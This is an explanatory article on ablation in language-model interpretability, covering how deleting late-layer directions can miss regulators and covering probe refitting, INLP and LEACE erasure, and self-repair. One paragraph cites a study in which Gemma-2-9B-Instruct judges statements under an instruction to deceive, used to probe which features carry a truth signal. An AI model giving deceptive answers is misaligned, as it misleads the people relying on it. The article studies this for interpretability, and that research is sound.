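# Necessary and regulatory roles of late transformer layers in ablation studies

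## What ablation tests, and what necessary and regulatory mean

Ablation tests what the parts of a neural network contribute. A researcher replaces some of the network's internal activity with zero, an average or a value from another input, then runs the network again and observes its behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the method to brain lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a damaged region did. In large language models, the target is often one direction or a few in the late layers, which are roughly the last third of the processing steps between the input text and the prediction of the next word.

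Researchers often find that a late layer predicts a behaviour very well, but that deleting the predictive directions leaves the behaviour intact. For example, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fine-tuned small pretrained models to track how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested, then fitted a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a variable from a model's activations, at every layer. In Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%. Yet deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where it lowered task accuracy by 30.2 points. The contrast was starker in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model of a different design. The probe reached 99.0% accuracy at layer 23, but deleting its direction there reduced task accuracy by only 0.67 points, compared with 46.3 points at layer 19. The two large drops had standard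 deviations of about 20 points across four fine-tuning runs, so the pattern across layers is more certain than the exact sizes of the drops.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that deleting the directions that encode nesting depth did not reduce performance on the harder test sets, although the probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67 on sequences like those in training. Deleting a few probe directions for another variable, distance, had almost no effect, while deleting the same number of random directions substantially reduced performance.

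If deleting the late directions causes no visible change, they may play no part in the behaviour. But the same null result would appear if the deletion had failed, if other components had made up for it, or if the deleted directions adjusted the behaviour without producing it.

### How a transformer builds its output

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer computes two outputs from it and adds both back. Attention, which consists of several parallel heads, brings in information from other positions, in practice earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on one position at a time. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream after layer l is

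z^l = z^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

where a^l is the attention output and m^l the MLP output. A layer can cancel earlier content only by adding its negative. Because the contributions add up, a component can influence any later component and not just those in the next layer, as Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out.

After the last layer, the final normalisation divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. The unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the vector into logits, one score per token. The model computes its next-token probabilities from these logits.

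The normalisation slightly complicates ablation because its divisor depends on the whole vector, so deleting one component's contribution also rescales all the others. For the same reason, a late component can lower the model's confidence without favouring any token, by lengthening the vector in a direction that the unembedding maps close to zero.

### Removing part of an activation

Subspace ablation removes only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen set of directions. Let h be the residual-stream vector at one position, and let U be a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. The edited vector is

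h′ = h − U(Uᵀh)

The product Uᵀh gives the component of h along each direction. Multiplying by U turns these components back into a vector, and subtracting that vector from h leaves the part of h outside the subspace.

Suppose h = (3, 1) and we ablate a single direction, u = (0.6, 0.8). The extent of h along u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so we subtract 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves h′ = (1.44, −1.08). A later component that responds only to u then receives 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. One that responds to the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) still receives 1.8, but one that responds to the first coordinate receives 1.44 instead of 3. The deletion changes the input to every component whose direction overlaps with u, whether or not that component has to do with the variable under study.

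A drop in performance after ablation means little without a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to random directions of equal number or equal size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) bases its whole method on such a comparison, to estimate how much of the effect would follow from any perturbation of that size at that place.

Researchers also vary how much of a component they delete and at how many layers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) multiplies the subtracted term by a factor λ, where λ = 1 is full removal; with λ = 0.5 the example above gives (2.22, −0.04). A later layer can write the deleted component back into the stream, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction fitted at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out at all 80 layers. The paper studied replies that derail, which fell from 21 of 50 test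 items to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test halves were swapped. Deleting a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23.

The formula above replaces what it removes with zero, but other values are possible. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes six variants, of which three matter most for late layers. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, independently drawn input.

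*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) decomposes a component's output on input x into μ + δ(x), where μ is a fixed average and δ(x) is a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). By the same reasoning, resampling keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with the deviation for another input. In the two-dimensional example, if the average extent along u is 2.2, mean ablation changes the extent from 2.6 to 2.2 and yields (2.76, 0.68), which is much closer to the original vector than the zero-ablated (1.44, −1.08).

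None of these values is neutral. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that zeroing a component may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation can fail to distinguish between sets of heads. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, it lowered performance from about 60 to about 50 both for heads linked to reasoning and for a comparison set.

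Values taken from another input carry information from that input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with counterfactual ablation, which replaces each neuron's value with its value on a chosen alternative input. All three methods gave the same overall pattern, but counterfactual ablation reduced accuracy the most because it steered the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing the right information. Resampling is also noisy, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

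### Necessary and sufficient

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears or shrinks greatly without the component's contribution. It is *sufficient* if putting its activity into a run that lacks the behaviour produces the behaviour. To test necessity, Heimersheim and Nanda copy activations from a run without the behaviour into a run that has it and see which ones break the behaviour. To test sufficiency, they copy activations in the other direction and see which ones restore it.

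Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Suppose a behaviour depends on a component C, which is active only when both A and B are. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back while B is still corrupted, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If C instead needs only one of them, restoring either brings the behaviour back and corrupting either alone has no effect, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time will miss both. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) make the same point about circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a behaviour together. They explain that a redundant circuit is sufficient but not necessary, while a circuit that alone performs one sub-operation is necessary but not sufficient.

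Sometimes a component is both necessary and sufficient. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) searched each layer for the smallest subspace that preserves a model's performance on simple conditional inferences when everything outside it is removed. In middle layers, two dimensions were enough. Deleting only those two brought logical performance close to chance and largely spared the control tasks. "Sufficient" has a slightly different sense here, since the subspace maintains a behaviour rather than starting one in a run that lacks it. Even so, the two results together are about as strong as localisation evidence gets, and late layers often don't produce both.

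### What job the component does

Necessity concerns what happens when a component is removed, which is a separate question from what the component contributes while it is in place. The second question has at least three possible answers.

- A *source* computes the content or decision on which the behaviour depends.
- A *regulator* changes the strength, threshold or confidence of a behaviour whose content other components compute. A regulator that blocks or permits the behaviour is a *gate*.
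- A *readout* turns a decision already made into output tokens.

In a model that classifies statements as true or false, a middle-layer component that distinguishes the two is a source. A late component that lowers the score of the word "True" by the same amount on every statement is a regulator. A component that converts the classification into "True", "Yes" or "Correct", depending on the format of the question, is a readout.

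In measurement, "readout" also means whatever a probe decodes from a layer. This differs from the first meaning because a probe can decode information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough instrument recovers the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it.

Some researchers assign functions to whole regions of the network. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) treats the last layers as a progressive linear readout and leaves the final two out of its maps of attention during reasoning. This is a reasonable working convention, but it doesn't establish what any particular component in those layers does.

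A component can be necessary for a behaviour without regulating it. The unembedding is the plainest case. Without it the model produces no output, so it is necessary for every behaviour. But the same matrix applies to every prompt, so it cannot be what makes a model refuse one request and grant another. The bigram subnetworks that Chang and Bergen studied are close to this case. Such a subnetwork predicts the next token from the current token alone, and in Pythia 1B it contains 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings. Ablating it badly damages the model's predictions, and in sample generations the text collapsed into repetitions of one frequent token. Any coherent answer needs the subnetwork, but a prediction based on one token determines very little of what the answer will be.

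Less extreme cases are common. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For each task, they ablated its own circuit and the circuits for the other tasks. With one extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating the others did. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. Li and Subramani note that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task.

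The opposite crossing occurs with redundancy. If two components compute the same decision, deleting either changes nothing, and both are sources all the same.

Even a clear, specific ablation effect does not establish what the ablated component does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few active directions, called features. Deleting features that had weight in a truth probe and also affected the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers. Deleting an equal number of features that had weight only in the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. So the behaviour depended on some of what the probe decoded, but much of it had little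 effect.

But in a test on 800 statements, deleting 16 of the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a truth signal that had favoured "True". Deleting features that pushed every answer towards "True" by a fixed amount would produce equally lopsided flips, but those features would be regulatory.

### A threshold model

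A toy model with two numbers shows how an ablation test can miss a regulator entirely. A middle layer supplies a score s that varies by prompt, and a late layer adds r = −1 on every prompt. The behaviour appears when s + r is above 0.

| | s = 4 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3, behaviour present | −0.5, behaviour absent |
| Late layer deleted (r = 0) | 4, behaviour present | 0.5, behaviour present |
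| Middle layer deleted (s = 0) | −1, behaviour absent | −1, behaviour absent |

Deleting r has no visible effect on the prompt with s = 4, but it switches the behaviour on for the prompt with s = 0.5. The late layer does the same thing in both cases, and the results differ only because the prompts are at different distances from the threshold. Deleting s removes the behaviour from the first prompt, and copying s = 4 into the second produces it there, since 4 − 1 = 3. The score s is therefore the source of the behaviour and determines which prompts are candidates for it. The late layer is a regulator because it affects how high s must be for the behaviour to occur.

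The choice of prompts can determine the result of an ablation. Deleting r changes the visible behaviour only when s is above 0 and at most 1. A researcher who asks whether a behaviour "survives" naturally picks prompts on which the intact model shows it. In the toy model, all such prompts have s above 1, so the behaviour always survives the deletion. Detecting a component that holds a behaviour back requires prompts on which the intact model doesn't show the behaviour. Deleting the source, s, also changes nothing visible on the prompt with s = 0.5, because the behaviour was already absent.

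A continuous measure shows the effect of deleting r on both prompts. If s + r is the log-odds of the behaviour, deleting r raises the behaviour's probability from 95.3% to 98.2% on the first prompt and from 37.8% to 62.2% on the second. The log-odds rise by 1 both times. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous, roughly linear measures, such as the difference between two logits, because a yes-or-no measure misses large effects that do not cross a threshold.

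*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on a word-copying task, which the model got right on 99.5% of test sequences. When accuracy is this high, it can hide an ablation's effect, because the model can become less confident in its top token without changing its answer. The loss was visible in log-probability, which fell by an average of 0.412 nats when one of the five most influential heads was ablated, compared with 0.029 nats for randomly chosen heads.

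The type of ablation also matters. Because r equals −1 on every prompt, its mean and any resampled value are also −1. Mean and resample ablation would therefore replace r with the same value and show no effect on any prompt, by any measure. Zero ablation is cruder, but it is the only one of the three that reveals the late layer's contribution here.

Reversing the sign makes the regulator necessary. Let r = +1 and s = −0.4. The sum is 0.6, so the behaviour appears. Deleting r leaves −0.4, and the behaviour disappears. The late layer still carries no information about which prompts should produce the behaviour, but the behaviour on this prompt depends on that layer.

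The toy model leaves out most of what makes real networks hard to study, including later components that respond to the deletion. It is enough to establish that a null on prompts far from the threshold cannot rule out regulation. In a real model, a null result in a late layer has several possible explanations, and more than one may hold at once:

1. The deletion left the information in place along other directions. A null bears on causal use only if the ablation worked, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) stresses.
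2. Later components changed their own output and partly restored the behaviour, an effect known as self-repair.
3. The deleted part adjusts the scores or the confidence of an output that other components choose.
4. The deleted part holds the behaviour back, so that its removal could only make the behaviour stronger.
5. Earlier layers had already used the information, and the late layer contains a trace of it that the output no longer needs.

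## When ablation leaves the information in place

In most layers, a variable can be read in several ways, and a probe uses one of them. Deleting the probe's direction disables that probe, but other components may still be able to read the variable.

Jiang illustrates the problem with two coordinates. Let y be +1 or −1, and suppose a layer stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first coordinate has the direction (1, 0), and projecting that direction out leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now receives 0 on every input, so it does no better than chance. A new probe trained on h′ can use the second coordinate to recover y with no loss of accuracy.

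If later layers read y from the ablated first coordinate, the behaviour collapses even though the second coordinate still holds y. If they read it from the second, the behaviour doesn't change, even though the model may depend on y completely. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show whether the model depends on y.

### Refitting the probe

The remedy is to train a new probe on the ablated activations at the same layer. If the new probe is as accurate as the original, the ablation did not remove the variable.

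Jiang ran this check on small models trained for three tasks. In Parity, the model reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In S3, it applies a series of rearrangements to three objects and tracks which of the six possible orders results. The third is the bracket-nesting task. A transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent networks (the LSTM and the GRU) each learned all three tasks. All the models had four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and 128-dimensional activations. Jiang trained each architecture on each task from four random seeds.

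Refitted probes recovered to within 0.02 of their starting accuracy in 58 of 60 runs after the deletion of one direction. For the transformer on brackets, probe accuracy at layer 0 was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For Mamba on Parity, accuracy at layer 3 was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Refitted probes recovered even when Jiang deleted every direction the probe used. Yet on brackets, deleting a single direction reduced the models' task accuracy by nearly a third. Those models were sensitive to one format of the variable, but this doesn't show that they needed the variable itself.

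*Beyond Accuracy* found the same pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which processed the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. The study estimated ten directions that separate the languages' average activations, deleted them at a middle layer, and tested whether a linear probe could still identify the language. In three of the models, the accuracy of a frozen probe, trained before the deletion, fell from 100% to between 24% and 36% (at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, for example). Probes retrained after the deletion stayed above 99.7% in every setting, including deletions of 100 directions. The frozen probe alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that most of the language information was gone. It also failed when the study deleted high-variance directions chosen without language labels, so its failure was not specific to language.

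The probes in that study read activations edited at one layer, and the edited activations were not passed to later layers. A separate test on Qwen2.5-7B edited activations while the model processed the prompt, weakening the language directions in layers 10 to 19 and strengthening them in layers 20 to 27. In the most accurate configuration, correct answers rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of replies in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. Editing a subspace can therefore change behaviour even when the subspace holds only part of the relevant information.

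*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions that encode positions in a hierarchy, such as the nested steps of a calculation. Deleting these directions from two 14-billion-parameter models lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.5 points in one and 33.8 in the other. Deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by 2.8 and 6.2 points. The models clearly depended on those directions, but we can conclude that they depended on the hierarchical information itself only if a probe refitted after the deletion also fails to find it. There is reason to doubt that it would fail, since the original probes improved when given more than the ten directions Dawes and colleagues had kept.

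Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, object to this kind of check because the model is frozen, so its later layers cannot retrain on the edited activations as a new probe can. The model's behaviour depends on whether the information survives in a form that those layers already use. The researchers therefore score interventions with probes trained on unedited activations.

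The objection means that a successful refit shows only that the variable is still present, since the model may not use what is left. But the frozen probe's null result still doesn't show that the variable is gone. In the (y, y) example, only a probe fitted after the deletion would detect the second copy, which the later layers may have used all along.

### Deleting the wrong thing

Jiang documents two technical faults that can make a deletion miss its target. The first comes from standardisation. Researchers usually rescale each coordinate to equal variance before fitting a probe. Converting the probe's direction back divides each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation, which inflates the weights on coordinates that hardly vary. The activations may then vary little along the resulting direction, so deleting it removes very little. In the pretrained Mamba-130M on Parity, the probe's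 direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it reduced relative accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang treats a single-direction result as uninterpretable when the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one.

The second fault is to fit the probe on one vector and ablate another. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the residual stream that preceded it, so code that stores only the residual stream is one block behind. The two vectors differ by a relative distance of 0.31 in the middle of the network but by more than 0.90 at either end. In Pythia, the last entry in the standard list of hidden states comes after the final normalisation, but an ablation of the last block acts before it. Both mismatches are easy to overlook, and they strongly affect the last layers.

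### Iterative nullspace projection

If deleting one direction is not enough, the obvious next step is to keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Fit a linear probe for the variable on the layer's activations.
2. Project the directions that the probe uses out of every activation.
3. Fit a new probe on what remains, and project out its directions too.
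4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Each round's directions are at right angles to all the earlier ones, so a researcher can delete the subspace they span in a single step. In the two-coordinate example, the first round removes (1, 0) and the second removes (0, 1), leaving nothing for the third probe to detect. Real activations can take far more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 to remove gender from a set of word vectors.

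In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test what a model relies on. They erased a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, a 12-layer model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how well it could still predict words. They stopped erasing when the last probe's accuracy was within one point of the majority-class rate.

At BERT's final layer, a probe identified broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, with 92.3% accuracy. Erasing this information took 264 directions and lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas deleting 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe also identified the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing that information, which took 36 directions, left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% originally. Unlike a null result from deleting a single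 direction, this result comes with evidence that the linearly encoded information was gone, so it supports the conclusion that BERT's output step did not rely on linearly encoded phrase boundaries at that layer. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure.

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the missing property accounted for the drop in accuracy. They supplied the correct labels alongside the erased activations and fine-tuned the output step to use them. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for syntactic dependencies, where erasure had removed 738 directions. Erasing the dependencies had therefore also removed other useful information.

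### Random subspaces of equal size

Erasing a subspace removes everything that lies in it, including content unrelated to the variable. The size of this side effect can be estimated from a random k-dimensional subspace, which contains on average k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector in d dimensions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 100 random directions accounted for 2.8% of the differences between translations in Qwen2.5-7B, which matches the estimate for its 3,584-dimensional activations (100/3,584 ≈ 2.8%).

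Deleting one random direction from a layer that wide is almost harmless. Deleting 256 of 768 directions removes a third of a typical vector's squared length, and deleting 100 of 128 removes 78%. Cuts that large might well break a behaviour whatever the directions encode, so only damage beyond that of the matched random control is evidence about the chosen directions.

However, ablations of equal size can disturb a model unequally, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. The variance along a probe's direction may be tens of times that along a random one. For single directions, Jiang therefore added a stricter control, using random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Removing these lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.004 in any of 32 comparisons, so where removing the probe's direction did lower accuracy, the amount of variance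 removed did not explain the drop.

### What erasure did to Jiang's models

Jiang then applied INLP to the same small models, with a limit of 100 directions, and deleted the resulting subspace while each model ran. The measure is the relative drop, (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance), where 1 means that the model has fallen to chance. On Parity and S3, single-direction deletions had produced relative drops of only 0 to 4.9%. Erasure produced these:

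| Model | Parity: erased | Parity: random | S3: erased | S3: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.945 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Mamba | 0.464 | 0.000 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.972 | 0.000 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| LSTM | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 0.779 | 0.024 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten cells, erasure cost between 0.78 and 0.98 of relative accuracy, while random subspaces of the same size cost at most 0.039. The earlier near-zero drops had therefore said little about whether the models needed these representations. (An appendix to the paper lists larger single-direction drops on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which do not fit the 0 to 4.9% range. Even these are well below the corresponding erasure results.)

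The table's results are less clear than they look, because in seven of the ten cells some or all runs reached the limit before the probe fell to chance. The LSTM lost almost all its accuracy on Parity, yet a fresh probe could still read parity 86% of the time, against 50% for chance. By Jiang's own standard, that drop shows that the model needed the deleted directions, but not whether it needed the variable in every form. Mamba-2 provides the best evidence, because its task performance collapsed and fresh probes were close to chance on both tasks, at 51.7% on Parity and 18.4% on S3 (where chance is 16.7%).

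On the bracket task, all runs reached the limit of 100 directions. Deleting 100 random directions lowered the transformer's performance by 0.586, compared with 0.932 for erasure, so Jiang compared the models at 32 directions instead. At that number, the transformer lost 0.829 from erasure and 0.038 from random deletion. The two Mamba versions lost 0.564 and 0.672 from erasure and at most 0.032 from random deletion. The LSTM and GRU results were weaker evidence because random deletion alone lowered their performance by 0.281 and 0.140.

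The only true null in the grid was a Mamba run on Parity, where the intervention removed the linearly readable variable and the model still solved the task with no loss. INLP finished after 23 directions, and a fresh probe then scored 0.514 against a chance level of 0.5.

Even this run is puzzling, because the deletion was at layer 3, the last of the four. Usually only normalisation and a linear output layer follow the last layer. If that holds here, the output layer is much like a probe and should fail when every probe fails. The normalisation is not linear, so it may have exposed a nonlinear trace of parity to the output layer. The fitted probe may also have missed a weak direction that the output layer used. Because results varied so much between seeds, Jiang does not treat the run as evidence of anything special about Mamba.

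In the same test, larger, pretrained models lost much of their accuracy, but the deletions didn't fully erase the information. After fine-tuning on Parity, Pythia-160M lost 0.71 of its relative accuracy when Jiang deleted up to 256 directions at one of layers 9 to 11 of 12 (layers numbered from 0). Mamba-130M lost 0.89 at layer 22 or 23 of 24. Deleting random subspaces reduced relative accuracy by only 0.024 for Pythia and 0.013 for Mamba. But across both models and the Parity and bracket tasks, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the 256-direction limit, and fresh probes on Parity still averaged 0.538 for Pythia and 0.635 for Mamba. On the bracket task, deleting random subspaces reduced Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.418.

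Jiang regards these drops as a lower bound on the drop that complete erasure would cause. That holds only if the drops come from losing the target variable. If the deleted directions also carried other information the models needed, the figures could equally be too high.

### Damage from erasing too much

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) showed that this side effect can be serious by repeating the BERT experiments with INLP and with two methods that delete far fewer directions. BERT's accuracy without any deletion was 94.1%.

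| Property | Method | Directions | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
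| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion of the same size, so its large drops were not evidence that BERT used those properties. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and deletions this large leave almost none of them. The smaller deletions brought probes about as close to the majority-class rate as INLP did, and they passed the random control every time. They also gave much lower estimates of what the properties contribute. Removing dependency information lowered BERT's accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 under INLP.

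*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Removing a few directions can therefore be enough, as long as it makes the class means equal. In the (y, y) example, the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Deleting the first coordinate leaves means of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which still differ. Deleting the diagonal direction between the two means sends both to (0, 0) in a single step. INLP needed two rounds only because its first probe happened to use one coordinate. The number of directions INLP removes is therefore a poor guide to how many the variable occupies.

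Mean projection deletes the directions that separate the class means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single such projection on word vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less. LEACE also equalises the class means, but does so while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It rescales the activations to equal variance in every direction, projects out the directions that covary with the variable, and reverses the rescaling.

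Repeating Jiang's experiments with LEACE would help separate the effect of losing the variable from the side effects of deleting up to 100 of 128 dimensions. The random subspaces in those experiments matched the erased ones in size but not necessarily in variance, so they only partly control for those side effects.

Canby and colleagues describe a trade-off between completeness, how thoroughly an intervention changes the target, and selectivity, how well it spares everything else. They used INLP to try to erase grammatical number (singular or plural) from the final layer of BERT. At its best setting, INLP scored 0.78 for selectivity but only 0.33 for completeness, which means that their probes still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. A related method that used the same kind of classifiers to swap singular and plural scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for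 selectivity.

Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores badly partly because it produces activations that match no real input. An activation changed from singular to plural can match a real plural noun, but one with number erased matches nothing in English, which has no nouns without number. A probe trained on ordinary activations may behave erratically on an erased one, and so may the rest of the model.

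### Nonlinear encodings

These methods all remove information that a linear probe can detect, but a layer can also encode a variable nonlinearly. Suppose a layer stores two independent values a and b, each +1 or −1, and the variable of interest is their product, y = ab. The activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for y = +1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for y = −1. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy loss would do no better than chance. INLP would stop before removing anything and LEACE would change nothing, although a later MLP could still compute y.

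Removing the information that a linear classifier uses can leave a nonlinear trace. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors in *Null It Out*, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues tried to block nonlinear classifiers too. They blocked the type they had trained against, but other types could still recover the information. In 2026, Jiang still describes the complete removal of nonlinear information as an open problem. In Jiang's models, a nonlinear probe improved on the linear one by at most 0.75 points at the key layers, which suggests that the encoding there was mostly linear. But Jiang compared the probes on intact activations, and a nonlinear trace could matter more once the linear copy is gone.

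Information that a linear probe misses should matter less in the last layers, where the model has few nonlinear steps left to use it. Consistent with this, Canby and colleagues found that in BERT, nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 of 12, and a linear edit was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. A linear probe's failure to find the information is therefore better evidence of removal near the output than in the middle layers.

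### Information that comes back

Even when erasure succeeds at one layer, later layers can recover the information. Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. After erasure in any of the first seven layers, later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, because the network had largely recovered the information. After erasure in the upper layers, they lost 17 to 46 points. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, however, early erasure lowered later probes' accuracy more than late erasure did.

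*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar recovery in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model that had memorised seven sequences of text. After a probe's direction was projected out at depth 4, the signal that distinguished memorised text fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but it had partly returned by depth 6. The model still recited the sequences, and their log-probability fell by no more than 0.116 nats per token. Refitting a probe only at depth 4 would not have detected the recovery, so the check also has to include the layers after the deletion.

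## When the rest of the network compensates

Even if a deletion removes the information completely, the output may barely change, because every later component receives a different input and may write something different into the residual stream. To find out how much of an ablation's effect these responses hide, researchers measure the effect twice, once with the later components free to respond and once with them frozen.

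### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y be the score of interest, often the logit of the intact model's top token. Let z be the normal output of the component under test and z′ its replacement. Let m stand for the outputs of all the other components in the intact run, and m′ for their outputs once they have responded to the ablation. In the definitions that McGrath and colleagues take from causal inference:

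total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)

direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect on the logits. Calculating the direct effect requires no second run, because layer outputs add up. Multiplying the component's output by the unembedding, with the final normalisation's divisor fixed at its value in the intact model, gives the amount that output adds to each logit. With the divisor fixed, the total effect is the sum of the direct effect and the indirect effect through later layers.

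Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Deleting the head has a direct effect of −0.5 on that logit, but the total effect is only −0.2 because later parts of the model restore 0.3. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between the two effects.

A large direct effect with a small total effect can arise in two ways, which McGrath and colleagues separate with a toy model, y = x + f(x, u). The component x normally equals the input u, and an ablation sets it to 0. The later component f either cancels x, so that f = −x, or replaces it, so that f is 0 while x is intact and u once x is gone. With u = 3:

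| | Intact output | Output with x ablated |
|---|---|---|
| f cancels x | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| f replaces x | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

In both rows, ablating x has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of 0. When f cancels x, x contributes nothing to the final output even in the intact model. When f replaces x, x supplies the whole output until it is ablated. Because the ablation effects are identical, the way to tell these cases apart is to check f in the intact run, where it is −3 if f cancels x and 0 if f replaces x.

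Cancellation in real models is usually partial. If a suppressing component outputs f = −0.7x, deleting x lowers the total output by 0.3x. The measured self-repair is 0.7x even though no component has taken over x's role, because the suppressing component no longer has x to suppress.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts. They measured how much every layer contributed directly to the logit of the original top token before and after this ablation.

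For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later components of their input. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

The per-layer measurements show which layers compensated for the ablation. When the researchers ablated the attention output at layer 18, the attention output at layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many of the late MLPs, which lowered the top token's score in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation.

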